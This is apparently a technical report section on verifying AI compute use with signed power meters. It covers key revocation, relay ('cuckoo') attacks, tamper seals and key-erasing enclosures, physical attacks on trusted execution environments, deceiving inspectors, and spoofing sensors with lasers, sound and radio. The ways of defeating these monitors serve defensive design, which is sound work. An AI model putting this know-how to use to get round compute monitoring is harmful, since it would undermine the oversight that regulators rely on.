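On 27 August 2025, Nikon released firmware that let its Z6III camera sign images under the C2PA standard. Eight days later, PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reported that Adam Horshack, a photographer, had obtained a valid signature on a picture the camera had not taken. The camera's multiple-exposure mode can combine a new exposure with an earlier image from the memory card. Horshack used an image from a second camera that had no certificate, and made the new exposure completely black. The signed result passed the public verification tool of the Content Authenticity Initiative, which promotes the standard.

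Z System User's *Nikon Z System News and Commentary* explains that the firmware had not checked whether the earlier image was authentic. Horshack later got the camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that this was an exact digital copy rather than a photograph of a screen. Horshack needed two consumer cameras and did not have to extract a key or alter the camera's firmware.

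Most of the procedure would not have caught this. The key and certificate were genuine, and the firmware's hash would have matched the approved version because the approved version contained the fault. Signing in the main processor also made the mistake possible, since that processor handles images from the memory card as well as from the sensor. A sensor that signed only its own pixels could not have signed the pug image. ProvCam's single configuration may be a drawback for photographers, but it has a similar benefit.

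Power meters could have the same flaw. For example, a meter might fill gaps left by a power cut with figures from the operator's server. If it then signs the whole record, the operator can choose some of the signed figures. A designer should therefore ask for a list of every way that data can enter the signed message, as well as the firmware hash.

### Taking back a certificate

Nikon suspended its service and then told registered users that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued since the launch. Genuine photographs lost their proof of origin along with the fakes. Cameras that already had a certificate could keep signing after the suspension, as long as their owners did not connect them to Nikon's cloud.

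Revocation should have solved that problem, but the common verification tools did not check for it by default. When Horshack switched the check on, his fake images failed verification. He asked the developers of one widely available tool to make the check automatic. PetaPixel noted that Nikon could not force this change because other people maintain the tools. Heise's *Photo news* reported that other verification sites were still accepting the fakes. What Digital Camera's *Nikon Z6 lll gets shooting boost* lists several exposure and autofocus fixes in the camera's later firmware, version 2.01, but does not list the signing feature among the changes.

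A Verifier who runs its own checks can avoid the problem with default settings, but would find it harder to avoid losing genuine evidence. If a fault affects every meter of one model, revoking all their certificates leaves the data centre unmonitored until someone repairs or replaces the meters, and casts doubt on months of earlier readings. If the Verifier continues to accept the readings, the Prover can exploit the fault. Using two models from different manufacturers would at least keep half the meters in service.

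Apple has tried to make revocation less drastic. TechSpot reports that the cloud service gives each photograph a confidence score, based on whether it has the characteristics expected of Apple's camera hardware. Apple can then revoke a single image or all the images from one sensor. An overseer could do something similar by comparing a suspect meter's readings with those of neighbouring meters. ProvCam leaves revocation to existing methods.

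A Prover might even want its meter's key revoked. If the meter had recorded something incriminating, a Prover that could extract the key could leak it and then argue that anyone might have forged the record. The Verifier's best protection is to collect readings as the meter produces them and have a third party timestamp them. A key leaked in June does not cast doubt on a reading timestamped in March, unless someone had already secretly copied the key by March.

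### The right signature from the wrong device

Even if every key is safe and every certificate valid, the Verifier may be communicating with a different device from the intended one. Zhang and colleagues consider a person checking whether the security hardware in her own computer or phone is active. A second computer that she trusts acts as the Verifier. It sends a random number and a temporary secret key, both encrypted so that only genuine security hardware can read them. The hardware decrypts them and signs the random number together with a keyed hash of the software it has loaded. A correct answer proves that genuine hardware somewhere, though not necessarily in her device, has loaded the right software.

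A correct answer to a challenge doesn't prove that it came from the hardware in the user's own device. Malware on her device can forward the challenge to an accomplice's working device with the same kind of hardware, then pass back the answer. Parno and colleagues called this a "cuckoo attack". The malware needs only a network connection and doesn't have to break any cryptography.

In a data centre, the Prover could take a challenge meant for the meter on a busy row of servers and forward it to a genuine meter on an idle row. Processor attestation has the same limitation, since it does not show which rack the processor is in.

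Zhang and colleagues discuss two remedies from Parno's work. The manufacturer can build a direct physical channel into the device, such as a light wired to the security hardware, or give the user the device's public key in advance, perhaps by printing it on the case. Their own method needs neither, but after the first exchange the device must also attest to something about its physical surroundings, which the user compares with what she can see. They built versions based on location, the surrounding scene and a direct line of sight between the two machines. The last is the most secure because it also resists an accomplice who uses screens and other equipment to imitate the surroundings.

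For a fixed meter, the most practical way to defeat forwarding to another meter is to know the public key in advance. An inspector who installs the meter can record its key K and the cable it is on, and the Verifier then accepts answers about that cable only if their signatures verify under K. Apple similarly records which sensor belongs with which security processor in its phones, and its cloud service checks that the two match. This prevents anyone from moving a genuine sensor into another device to pass off fake photographs as real.

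The final photograph, however, does not reveal which phone took it. Apple designed the system so that outsiders cannot tell whether two images came from the same device, which protects photographers in dangerous places. ProvCam uses one fixed key per camera, so a person's videos can be linked, which Liu and colleagues treat as a privacy problem. An overseer needs to link recordings from the same device, so it cannot adopt a consumer design whose public signature identifies only the type of device without changes to that design.

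The inspector's record also becomes wrong if someone moves the meter to another cable. The Verifier would need a seal on the mounting, a camera or a return visit to detect the move.

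## Protect the device and its key from physical attack

A power meter that monitors a data centre has to be installed in the Prover's building. The Prover's technicians can reach it at any hour, and they may have bought an identical meter to practise on. They might copy its key and sign invented figures, replace the probe that sends current measurements to the signing circuit, or move the meter to a cable that carries less current. They can also unplug it.

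A strong case makes it harder to copy the key or alter the circuit, but it doesn't prevent someone from unplugging the meter. As readings become harder to forge, a dishonest Prover has more reason to stop them instead.

How much protection a device needs depends on what overseers want from it. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose fitting AI chips with a small processor that checks how they are used and an enclosure that protects it. If the aim is only to verify past use, they consider a tamper-evident enclosure sufficient, provided nobody could tamper with a large number of devices unnoticed. If the aim is to prevent forbidden use, the enclosure must disable the chip before an intruder can get around the checks. Although a meter only reports, tamper evidence alone may not be enough for it, because someone who copied its key could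 sign false readings until the next inspection. This is a good reason for the meter to erase the key when someone breaks in.

### Seals and the people who inspect them

A seal is useful only if an inspector can compare it with a record of its original state. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, suggests embedding a device's electronics in transparent resin filled with reflective particles. The auditing body knows exactly where the particles are, so anyone who cut into the resin and refilled the hole would have to put them back in the same places to avoid detection.

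Distrust's *Tamper evidence methods*, a security guide, recommends vacuum-sealing the whole object in coloured filler and comparing photographs taken before and after. This protects the ports as well, whereas putting glitter on the screws leaves them exposed. The guide also recommends signing the photographs, because an attacker who could swap the reference photograph could replace the filler without being noticed. It claims that there are no known attacks on this method when done properly, but that means little unless skilled attackers have tried hard to find one.

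Seals of this kind need no power and cause no heat problems on a device that runs as cool as a meter. The main expense is the inspectors' time. Petrie and Aarne think the seals and round-the-clock cameras used to monitor nuclear material would be fairly simple to adapt, especially as data centres usually have cameras already. They acknowledge that some Cold War seals can apparently be broken, but doubt that anyone could break the seals on a large fraction of a data centre's chips without being caught.

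MIRI gives a formula for testing that argument. If a fraction p of the devices is compromised and inspectors check n of them at random, the probability of finding at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose 100,000 chips are in servers of eight, and each server has its own meter, for a total of 12,500 meters. A Prover that wanted to hide the work of 5% of the chips would have to compromise 625 meters. Inspectors who checked 59 meters would have a 95% chance of finding at least one compromised meter. If the Prover compromised 1% of the meters, inspectors would need to check 299 to have the same chance.

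These figures assume that every inspection of a compromised meter reveals the tampering. If an inspector notices it only one time in five, p is multiplied by 0.2, and the 59 inspections have a 45% chance of finding a compromised meter instead of 95%. If the Prover can open the seal without leaving a visible trace, no number of inspections will help. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working draft, points out that a Prover can secretly test attacks on replicas and use only those that prove reliable. The seal's real detection rate may therefore be lower than the rate the Verifier measured in its own trials. Scale still helps the Verifier, because opening 625 meters takes time and probably several people, any of whom might reveal the tampering.

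Inspectors can raise the detection rate by X-raying devices to find differences from the design, or by having a laboratory take them apart. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, suggest asking the owners of exported chips to return a random few at short notice. This would be easier with meters, because an inspector could replace one and take the old one away without stopping a server. MIRI thinks that not knowing what a laboratory might find would deter the Prover, but it describes this as an intuition and is unsure whether attackers or inspectors would have the advantage.

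### Cases that erase the key

A tamper-responding meter itself detects the intrusion. In one common design, a fine conductor winds through the walls of the case, and a circuit continuously measures its capacitance or resistance. Drilling or cutting through a wall changes the measurement, and the circuit erases the key. Immler, Obermaier and colleagues explain that a battery usually powers this circuit, and that the drawbacks of such designs often hamper their adoption. The battery keeps the circuit running if an intruder cuts the power before opening the case, but the meter can stay sealed only as long as the battery lasts, unless the battery is outside the protected part.

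Some attacks don't require anyone to open the case. Petrie and Aarne describe how a disturbance in the supply voltage can make some devices accept unauthorised firmware. Designers can repeat the signature check and compare the results, and they can add sensors for abnormal voltage, temperature, radiation and laser light. Petrie and Aarne recommend letting several sensors trigger the response independently, so that an attacker can't disable it by defeating one sensor.

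A different design does not store the key. The device derives the key each time it needs it from tiny physical irregularities that nobody can reproduce, such as those in the electrical properties of a mesh in the wall. Engineers call this a physically unclonable function. Breaking the wall changes the measurements, so the device can no longer derive its key. This design works without a battery, but deriving the key may take seconds, whereas an active sensor can respond within about a millisecond. The key is also present in the device's wiring while in use, so the designer must place that wiring where nobody can probe it without first damaging the wall.

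| Protection | What happens if someone opens the case | How the Verifier finds out | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seal or resin with a recorded pattern | The pattern changes | An inspector compares it with the record | Inspectors' time, and traces they may miss |
| Monitored mesh | The device erases its key | The device stops signing | Battery, false alarms |
| Key derived from the case | The device can no longer derive its key | The device stops signing when it next needs the key | Slow response |

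After a device erases its key, the Verifier can still check earlier readings with the public key. But the erasure doesn't reveal that a break-in has happened. Petrie and Aarne therefore suggest that each device send a frequent "all OK" signal and that someone investigate any device that misses one. A meter that answers regular challenges already provides such a signal.

The best evidence that these cases work comes from devices that protect cryptographic keys for purposes such as banking. FIPS 140, now in its third version, is a US standard for such devices, and certification includes assessing their physical defences. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four products with the highest rating, level 4, sold by IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, although someone had broken an older IBM model. The manufacturers publish little about how the defences work, which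 makes it hard for a Verifier and a Prover who distrust each other to agree that a product is sound.

Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat even the best current enclosures, but cannot estimate what this would cost per device. The cost matters because a Prover could instead buy extra chips and hide them elsewhere. Baker and colleagues' estimate for replacing H100s works out to $30,000 each, or $150 million for 5,000. Defeating 625 meters to free the same number of chips would be cheaper only if it cost less than $240,000 per meter. A method that is expensive to develop but cheap to repeat could easily cost less than that.

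### False alarms

A case that erases its key too readily can leave the Verifier with no readings. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021) describes a system that sends radio waves through an enclosure and records how the walls and contents affect them. A large deviation from the reference recording triggers an alarm, and the device can then erase its secrets. The system can monitor a whole server without a mesh around it, but heat and moving fans in computing equipment may also affect the signal, which makes false alarms hard to avoid.

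Researchers tested an empty metal box and a working Dell server, inserting metal needles through holes 2.5 millimetres wide to simulate intrusions in a repeatable way. The server's lid had 636 holes, but the components underneath left only 170 usable. The researchers varied the number of active processor cores, which produced rapid temperature swings, and the server logged its fan speeds. A working server is a more realistic test than an empty box, but Petrie and Aarne note that the detection tests used only metallic probes. A plastic or glass tool might disturb the radio waves less.

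The system also depended on attackers being unable to predict how tampering would affect the signal. A follow-up, *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025), questions that assumption, because a determined attacker might practise on a real or simulated copy of the enclosure. It adds a panel whose reflection of radio waves can be changed electronically.

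Even rare false alarms add up in a large data centre. If each of the 12,500 meters had one every ten years, about three or four meters would erase their keys every day. Each would then be useless until someone inspected it and installed a new key. *Towards autonomous physical security defenses using machine learning* objects more generally that fixed tamper responses can make the systems they protect unavailable. A Prover could also shake or heat a meter until it erased its key, then blame an accident. A designer could reserve erasure for clear signs that something has penetrated the case, and have the meter send a signed warning for anything less, but an intruder could then learn to stay below the threshold.

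### Enclosing the AI chips themselves

A Verifier that relies on a chip's own counters or attestation needs to protect the chip as well as the meter. Protecting the chip is much harder because its heat has to get through the enclosure, and an NVIDIA B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, according to Petrie and Aarne. An enclosure that fits between the chip and its cooling plate must be very thin and conduct heat well. A larger one that surrounds both needs openings for air or liquid.

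Petrie and Aarne suggest passing cooling air through metal-coated foam that leaves no straight path into the enclosure, while a radio sensor checks that the foam's shape hasn't changed. With liquid cooling, the coolant could circulate in a closed loop inside the enclosure and transfer its heat to a second loop at the wall. Their report does not describe tests of either design.

Maintenance is also a problem, because AI chips fail often. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* cites 419 interruptions over 54 days while Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, or about 0.17 per chip per year. If that rate held elsewhere, enclosures with more chips would have more interruptions.

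| Enclosed unit | AI chips | Expected interruptions a year |
|---|---|---|
| One chip | 1 | 0.17, or one in about six years |
| One server | 8 | 1.4 |
| One large rack | 72 | 12 |
| Eight large racks | 576 | 100 |

Many interruptions would not require anyone to open the enclosure, so the table gives only a rough upper estimate of how often it would be opened, but it still shows the main trade-off. A rack-sized enclosure is quicker to design because it doesn't have to fit around the parts of a particular chip. But the Verifier would have to supervise frequent repairs, and an intruder who got inside would have access to 72 chips at once. Petrie and Aarne suggest adding spare chips so the rack can keep running after a few failures. This is easier in a rack whose chips communicate through central switches than in a grid like Google's, where one failed chip can disrupt the routes between the others.

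They estimate that developers would accept extra costs of 1–2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulation required it, and 20% if senior decision-makers strongly supported it. A separate meter avoids most of these difficulties. It gives off little heat, and technicians can replace a failed chip without opening the meter.

Proposals from 2026 enclose larger units. MIRI describes a sheet-metal enclosure around a group of eight racks, with doors for maintenance and bends in the openings for air, water and cables. The enclosure is mainly meant to stop hidden equipment from communicating with the outside by radio. The design relies on guards, cameras and unannounced inspections to prevent tampering with the enclosure. MIRI estimates that the enclosure, jammers, sensors and inspections would together cost less than 1% of the price of the chips and other equipment inside, but it has not built the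 system, and the estimate covers only parts and comes from three weeks of research.

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) also calls for shielded racks, built to a US National Security Agency specification, for systems that handle the most sensitive models. MIRI cites tests in which some such enclosures reduced radio signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their original power. These tests are good evidence that shielding can keep signals in, but they don't show whether an enclosure would reveal a break-in. The standard also requires future AI chips to protect models even when someone physically attacks the hardware.

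At least one company, TamperSec, is trying to meet that demand. In a recruitment notice that jonathan h posted on the forum LessWrong, the company claims that its enclosures for AI hardware prevent even nanometre-scale modifications to chips. A job advertisement is weak support for such a strong claim, so a Verifier would want independent attempts to break the product.

### Forged attestations

Three physical attacks published in 2025 showed that an attestation may prove little when an attacker has the machine. Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail all defeat trusted execution environments by targeting the connection between a processor and its memory. According to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025), WireTap undermined two blockchain services, Secret Network and Crust. Both had relied on attestation to confirm that someone running one part of the network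 could not interfere with other users' programs or data. After the attack, any untrusted user could present valid attestations.

TEE.fail affected every Intel processor that supported the company's current trusted execution environments. According to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, the attack gave attackers a signing key backed by an Intel certificate. They could read or change whatever ran in the protected area while the customer was assured that the device was secure. With this key, even another manufacturer's processor could produce an attestation that Intel's protection was active.

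NVIDIA's AI chips had a different weakness. Their attestation reports were not tied to the virtual machine that a chip was serving, so an attacker could use a valid report from one chip to impersonate another. This attack resembles forwarding challenges between meters, but here the manufacturer had left out the link that a Verifier would need to detect it.

Petrie and Aarne had written six months earlier that NVIDIA did not claim its confidential computing, which provides trusted execution environments on its chips, was secure against sophisticated physical tampering. That may be acceptable to a customer who trusts the owner of the building. But a cloud customer often can't tell whether a server is in a reputable facility or, as a security expert quoted in the report on the attacks put it, an attacker's basement. A Verifier knows where the server is, but the party it is checking owns the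 building.

A meter can avoid this weakness more easily than an AI chip can, because its program may be small enough to run entirely from memory inside the chip that holds the key. That would leave no external memory connection to attack. For AI chips, one response is to encrypt more connections. VentureBeat reports that NVIDIA's Vera Rubin system, announced in January 2026, encrypts every connection among its 72 AI chips and 36 general processors. That extends protection to parts of the system that previously lacked it. However, trusted execution environments already encrypted data in memory before 2025, and the attacks still succeeded, so only independent physical tests could show whether the new system is safe from them.

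Another response is to identify chips by something other than a key. Avellar and Grunewald rate location checks based on response times as highly effective for enforcing export controls. In such a check, a trusted server sends a chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply after one millisecond puts the device that answered within 150 kilometres. Several servers can narrow down the location. But if the owner has copied the chip's key to another device, that device can stay at the approved site and answer for a chip that is now abroad. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) proposes recognising each chip by its physical characteristics instead. The same idea might help show that a meter is still the original one. This would be secure only if nobody could imitate the fingerprint, which is a different assumption from keeping a key secret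 and needs separate testing.

### Guarding the site

Cankaya doubts that anyone can soon guarantee that hardware will resist every form of tampering by a highly capable adversary. He therefore relies mainly on guarding the site, with seals and protected keys as additional layers. The Verifier would continuously monitor the perimeter, the cables of its own sensors, and everyone who enters, including which devices they touch. Inspectors would check seals and sensors at random. Teams with members from different backgrounds would watch one another, making it harder to bribe or pressure an individual.

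Inspectors who visit a site can also be deceived. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 United States indictment of three men linked to the server manufacturer Super Micro. The men allegedly conspired to smuggle AI chips to China and set up non-working replicas of the missing servers for inspectors to find. The replicas had manufacturers' labels and serial number stickers, and one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm. An inspector who only compared serial numbers with a list could have approved the site.

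Avellar and Grunewald recommend that the company submit its representatives' names and credentials in advance. They say inspectors should check the people they meet against that list, inspect labels for tampering, and test whether the equipment works. For a meter, the test could be to switch on a known electrical load on its cable while the inspector watches the reading, which would also show that nobody had moved the meter since it was installed. Avellar and Grunewald consider remote video inspections cheaper but easier to stage, possibly with AI-generated footage.

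Some checks can run between visits. Missoula Technology and Development Center's *Electronic Physical Security Toolbox*, a guide from the US Forest Service, recommends sending a distinctive signal along the line between a sensor and its control unit. Bypassing the sensor changes the signal and sets off an alarm, but ageing cables and other maintenance problems can also set it off. MITRE's *Physical Enclosure Hardening* adds that operators should keep maintenance records. Without them, a Verifier could not tell a repair from an intrusion.

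### When the readings stop

Cankaya argues that a dishonest Prover must produce plausible false outputs as well as disable the Verifier's equipment, because the Verifier would notice if the expected messages stopped arriving. This is true of a Prover that wants to stay hidden. But the Verifier can't tell from a gap in the messages what happened during it, and a Prover may decide it would rather explain a gap than risk being caught forging a signature.

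A gap in delivery is less serious than a gap in measurement. A meter with its own memory and backup power can keep recording even when the Prover blocks its connection. The Prover can hand over the stored readings later, and the signatures and counters will show whether any are missing. The two sides can then settle a dispute over access without losing the record. But if someone disconnected the probe or switched off the meter, there are no readings to recover. It is therefore worth paying for enough storage to last through a long political dispute as well as a network failure.

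If measurements are missing, the Verifier can calculate how much computing could have gone unrecorded. In the earlier example, each chip performed 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. The time needed to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations depends on how many meters are not reporting.

| Silent meters | Unmonitored chips | Time to perform 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 99 years |
| 625 | 5,000 | 58 days |
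| 12,500 | 100,000 | Under 3 days |

Repairing a single failed meter can therefore wait until the next scheduled visit, but if the whole system fails for a weekend, the gap is nearly enough to hide a large training run. Scattered gaps can also matter. If every meter were off for 1% of the 90 days, the missing time would be enough for about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is above the lowest threshold that Koopmanschap and Barten found in proposed bans. The Verifier should add the computing that could have been done during these gaps to the total it already cannot account for, whether or not it can prove bad intent. This gives an honest Prover a reason to keep the meters working.

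The cause does matter when deciding how to respond. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem. If a Prover can dismiss every anomaly as a malfunction, it has little to fear from detection, but an agreement would soon collapse if the Verifier treated every fault as cheating. He recommends testing the system beforehand to learn which faults are typical, and agreeing on increasingly intrusive investigations that must end in a finding of either error or malice. If the tests show that three or four meters normally fail each day in different parts of the building, 600 failures in one hall on one night need a much better explanation. It also matters whether the Prover reported the failures promptly and let inspectors in.

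Such a procedure works only while the Prover wants to appear compliant. Cankaya argues that cheating is deterred when the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty for being caught is greater than the expected gain. A Prover that openly removes every sensor and expels the inspectors has already accepted that penalty. The signatures can't prevent the expulsion, although they will have kept the Prover from forging evidence of compliance.

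Petrie and Aarne consider ways to make open refusal less useful. Modified firmware could stop a chip from running unless a manufacturer or regulator periodically renewed its permission. Renewal could depend on recent evidence of compliance, so the chips would stop running if the readings stopped. Because someone might try to bypass the firmware physically, Petrie and Aarne also discuss enclosures that permanently destroy the chip when opened, for example by discharging a capacitor through it. With either approach, a false alarm could stop or ruin expensive hardware. A government may also refuse to install anything that lets foreigners switch off its data centres. If the Verifier lacks such powers, the agreement itself has to provide the consequences for expelling inspectors.

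Inspectors who regain access still have no record of what happened while they were shut out. They would have to count the chips again, check every seal and cable, and replace any key that someone might have copied. Even if every chip is still in place, the Prover may have trained a model during the gap and copied it to another site.

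## Check that the signal came from the real event

A meter with a secure key and approved software can pass every authentication challenge and still sign a false reading if someone altered the current, light or sound before the meter converted it to a number. According to Shoukry, Martin and colleagues (2016), in *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors*, later processing cannot repair such data.

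Fu and Long (2024) call sensors "a proxy for reality" in their lecture slides, *Protecting Health Care and Cyberphysical Systems*. A thermocouple, for example, produces a voltage that electronics convert into a temperature, so anything else that changes the voltage also changes the reported temperature. The current probe on a server's supply cable has the same weakness. A Prover may prefer exploiting this weakness to breaking into the meter, because it leaves the case and its seals intact.

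### Three ways to mislead a working sensor

Signal injection makes the sensor's output false. In a staged scene, the sensor measures correctly, but someone has arranged what is in front of it. Someone can also move a sensor so that it measures correctly but in the wrong place.

| Deception | Camera | Power meter | What might expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal injection | Intense light overwhelms part of the image | Radio interference adds a false signal in the probe's wires | Shielding, and checks for implausible signals |
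| Staged scene | The lens faces a screen showing old footage | Training disguised as inference draws real current | Another kind of measurement, or examination of the job |
| Moved sensor | The camera points at an idle aisle | The probe is on a quieter server's cable | Seals, or a known landmark or electrical load |

A signature on camera footage does not reveal that someone has put a screen in front of the lens. A distance measurement would, because it would show a flat surface where the footage shows a room. This is one reason to use different kinds of sensor together.

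Research on signal injection usually excludes staged scenes. Shoukry and colleagues assume that nobody has compromised the object being measured. *The System That Cried Wolf* (Shin, Noh and colleagues, 2020), a study of smoke detectors, likewise excludes an attacker who triggers an alarm by lighting a real fire. A defence that works in such studies may therefore do nothing against a Prover that changes the scene.

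### Experiments with sound, radio waves and light

Sound can move the parts inside some sensors. A common type of accelerometer measures acceleration from the movement of a tiny element on a chip. In *WALNUT*, Trippel, Weisse and colleagues (2017) used sound to make this element resonate, and could choose the digital values that the accelerometer delivered. A Verifier who fitted an accelerometer to a meter to detect anyone moving it would have to consider this attack.

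A sensor that samples at a fixed rate can record a fast vibration as a slow one, as the digitiser in Kimpson's experiment did with fast fluctuations in current. One defence is to vary the time between samples at random, which turns the steady false signal into something more like noise. A filter can also remove disturbances much faster than the signal of interest, but it can't remove interference at the signal's own frequencies without removing the signal too.

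The same limit affects heart implants, which have to detect slow electrical signals from the heart. Fu and Long describe a 2013 experiment, *Ghost Talk*, in which radio interference shaped like a heartbeat affected the pacing of four implantable devices. It worked from 0.68 to 1.57 metres away in open air. With the tips of the leads in salt water, the range for the two devices tested fell to 3 and 5 centimetres. Fu and Long present the short range as good news for patients, but it would be less reassuring for a Verifier whose meter is in the Prover's building, where a transmitter could be right beside it.

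Attacks that use light can work from farther away. Fu and Long also cite *Light Commands* (2020), in which lasers injected audio into voice-controlled systems through their microphones. Shin and colleagues used lasers to attack two commercial smoke detectors. These detectors send pulses of infrared light across a large hall to a reflector and sound an alarm when smoke weakens the returning light. The researchers could trigger false alarms in both products and suppress real ones.

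The researchers tested one unit of each product. To suppress alarms, their equipment picked up each pulse from the side and sent matching light to the receiver to make up for the light blocked by smoke. They simulated smoke with humidifier mist for one detector and with cardboard over part of the reflector for the other. The attack worked from about 30 degrees off the beam's axis on the first detector and 4 degrees on the second. The limit for triggering false alarms on the second detector was about 7 degrees. The researchers calculate that this would let someone 100 metres away reach a detector 12 metres up, but they didn't test this. The experiments are good evidence that the attacks can work, but don't establish how often they would succeed.

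Both detectors registered a fault during some of the attacks, but the faults looked like the result of dirt, poor alignment or a blocked beam. In the most common kind of wiring, a central control panel can't identify which detector has a fault or why. Shin and colleagues surveyed 16 products and found that only three supported wiring that can identify the detector. None had a defence against these attacks. A power meter should therefore include a separate warning of abnormal input in the signed message, together with the reading.

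Shin and colleagues also built a prototype detector with a software defence. It raised a security alarm if too much light arrived between pulses or a returning pulse was too strong. It correctly identified simulated smoke and both attacks. They argue that an attacker could not match the missing light exactly because smoke spreads at random. However, they did not test the prototype against an attacker who kept adjusting the light.

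In an earlier test on one of the commercial detectors, the researchers avoided both the alarm and the fault by adjusting the laser's power. They assumed that an attacker could read the signal strength on the detector's display. A Prover who can see a meter's live readings could tune an attack in the same way, so it would be safer to give the Prover its copy of the readings only after a delay.

Such attacks are still a concern. In *From bits to atoms*, a survey of safety in robots and autonomous vehicles, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that false laser signals can impair obstacle detection and that false satellite signals can corrupt a vehicle's position. They add that an unlucky reflection can cause the same failure as a deliberate laser pulse. A Verifier who detected an impossible reading would still have to find out whether an attack or an accident caused it.

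None of these experiments involved a power meter, so they don't show how hard it would be to deceive one. But the researchers mostly worked from a distance and with limited access, whereas a Prover would have the meter in its own building.

### Codes in the camera's view

The main defence is a physical challenge, in which the Verifier changes something in the scene unpredictably and checks that the reading changes to match. This works only if the attacker cannot sense the challenge and produce the right response in time. Unlike an ordinary cryptographic challenge, which tests whether the device holds a key, a physical challenge tests whether the signal is passing through the scene now.

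In *Using Visual Challenges to Verify the Integrity of Security Cameras*, Valente and Cárdenas (2015) put a display in a camera's view that showed a new random code every three seconds, and a computer checked that the right code appeared in the video. They mention a lottery whose security cameras had recorded only one second per minute. Signatures on those seconds would all have been valid, but prosecutors said the gaps gave the defendant time to tamper with the computers that generated the winning numbers.

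Valente and Cárdenas used random strings of 50 to 300 characters as challenges, shown as text or QR codes (square barcodes). A lamp that turns on and off would be a poor challenge, because an attacker would need only one old frame with the lamp on and another with it off. The method works with existing cameras and does not depend on their keys, but the Verifier must control the computer that generates the challenges.

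After image processing, the computer read 90% to 100% of the QR codes, depending on their length. It never failed more than twice in a row in normal operation, so the researchers set the alarm to go off at the fourth consecutive failure. Replayed footage set off the alarm immediately because it contained an old but readable code. An attacker could avoid the alarm by sending three frames with unreadable codes, which would hide the camera's real view for about nine seconds.

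After three correct answers the attacker could repeat the attack, so the camera could be blind half the time. Counting unreadable answers over a longer period would reveal this. Of the 1,200 challenges in an hour, up to 120 might be unreadable in normal operation, while the attacker would produce about 600. Text was safer in the short term because the computer could score partly correct answers. In the tests, a single false frame was enough to set off the alarm.

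Valente and Cárdenas consider the strongest attacker to be one who copies the current code into old footage. A forensic tool revealed the pasted area in their one example, but they acknowledge that attackers may be able to evade such tools. They hope that evading the tools would take too long for an attacker to answer a challenge every second or so. That hope was reasonable in 2015, but it is weak support for a system that has to last for years, since live television already inserts graphics into moving pictures with little delay.

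A camera that signs images inside the sensor would prevent pasting after capture. The Prover would then have to display old footage of the room, with a live copy of the code pasted in, on a screen in front of the lens. The camera would sign this picture, and the code would be correct. The challenge fails because anyone in the room can read the code, and copying it takes almost no computation.

A better challenge would affect the whole scene. *Improving the Security of Visual Challenges* considers attackers who capture and re-create the right code, and proposes new ways to detect them. It uses infrared lights and coloured bulbs as well as displays. A coloured lamp changes the light on every surface, so a forger would have to recolour the entire picture correctly. But a physical replica of the room under the same lamp would pass. These challenges are better at showing that a picture is recent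 than at showing which room it came from.

### Sensors that fall silent

Shoukry and colleagues developed PyCRA for active sensors, which send out a signal and measure what comes back. One type of wheel-speed sensor, for example, produces a magnetic field and measures how a rotating toothed ring disturbs it. PyCRA switches the outgoing signal off at random times. The ring produces no signal of its own, so anything the sensor still measures must come from somewhere else.

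The sensor normally sends a signal A(t). PyCRA changes this to u(t) × A(t), where u(t) is 1 most of the time and 0 during a challenge. If the measured signal y(t) is not zero while u(t) is 0, the sensor raises an alarm. An attacker who notices the silence can stop transmitting, but not instantly, because physical equipment takes time to respond.

The sensor can't stop instantly either. In one example, the attacker's signal took 2 milliseconds to disappear, while the sensor's own signal took about 35. PyCRA therefore uses a mathematical model to predict how its own signal will fade. It subtracts the prediction from the measurement, squares the difference and averages the result over the silent period. It raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold based on normal noise.

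The attacker also has to decide when the silence has ended. Shoukry and colleagues make this harder by bringing the signal back at reduced strength, so that noise partly hides it. Reducing the strength by a factor of β makes the attacker's delay β² times as long, so a signal at a third of normal strength gives nine times the delay. An attacker who resumes too early reveals the attack, and the chance of catching the attacker grows with the number of challenges. The calculation assumes that the attacker receives a noisy signal, and a better receiver or position would reduce that noise.

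In *Sampling Race*, Shin, Son and colleagues (2016) found a more basic problem with PyCRA. Its outgoing signal reaches the attacker as well as the object being measured, so the attacker learns when the silence begins. The researchers built PyCRA's authentication into a medical drop counter, which counts drops of medicine, and bypassed it completely with a low-cost microcontroller and a few crude electrical components. They concluded that no robust defence existed for active sensors in general.

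Small differences in timing matter. As a simplified example, suppose the sensor takes a reading every 5 milliseconds, its own signal stops immediately, and each silence begins at a random moment between readings. If an attacker's signal takes 2 milliseconds to stop, it leaves evidence only when a reading falls within those 2 milliseconds.

| | Slow attacker | Fast attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Time to stop transmitting | 2 milliseconds | 3 microseconds |
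| Chance of detection per challenge | 40% | 0.06% |
| Chance of detection in ten challenges | 99% | 0.6% |
| Challenges needed for a 95% chance | 6 | About 5,000 |

If the silence always began immediately after a reading, the sensor would never catch either attacker, because both would have stopped before the next reading. The sensor would need to take more than 300,000 readings a second to catch the fast attacker every time. Shin and colleagues reject PyCRA for this reason in their later work on smoke detectors. Smoke detectors don't otherwise need such precise timing, and a shield around the receiver or a limit on signal strength would be cheaper.

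### A room that answers by radio

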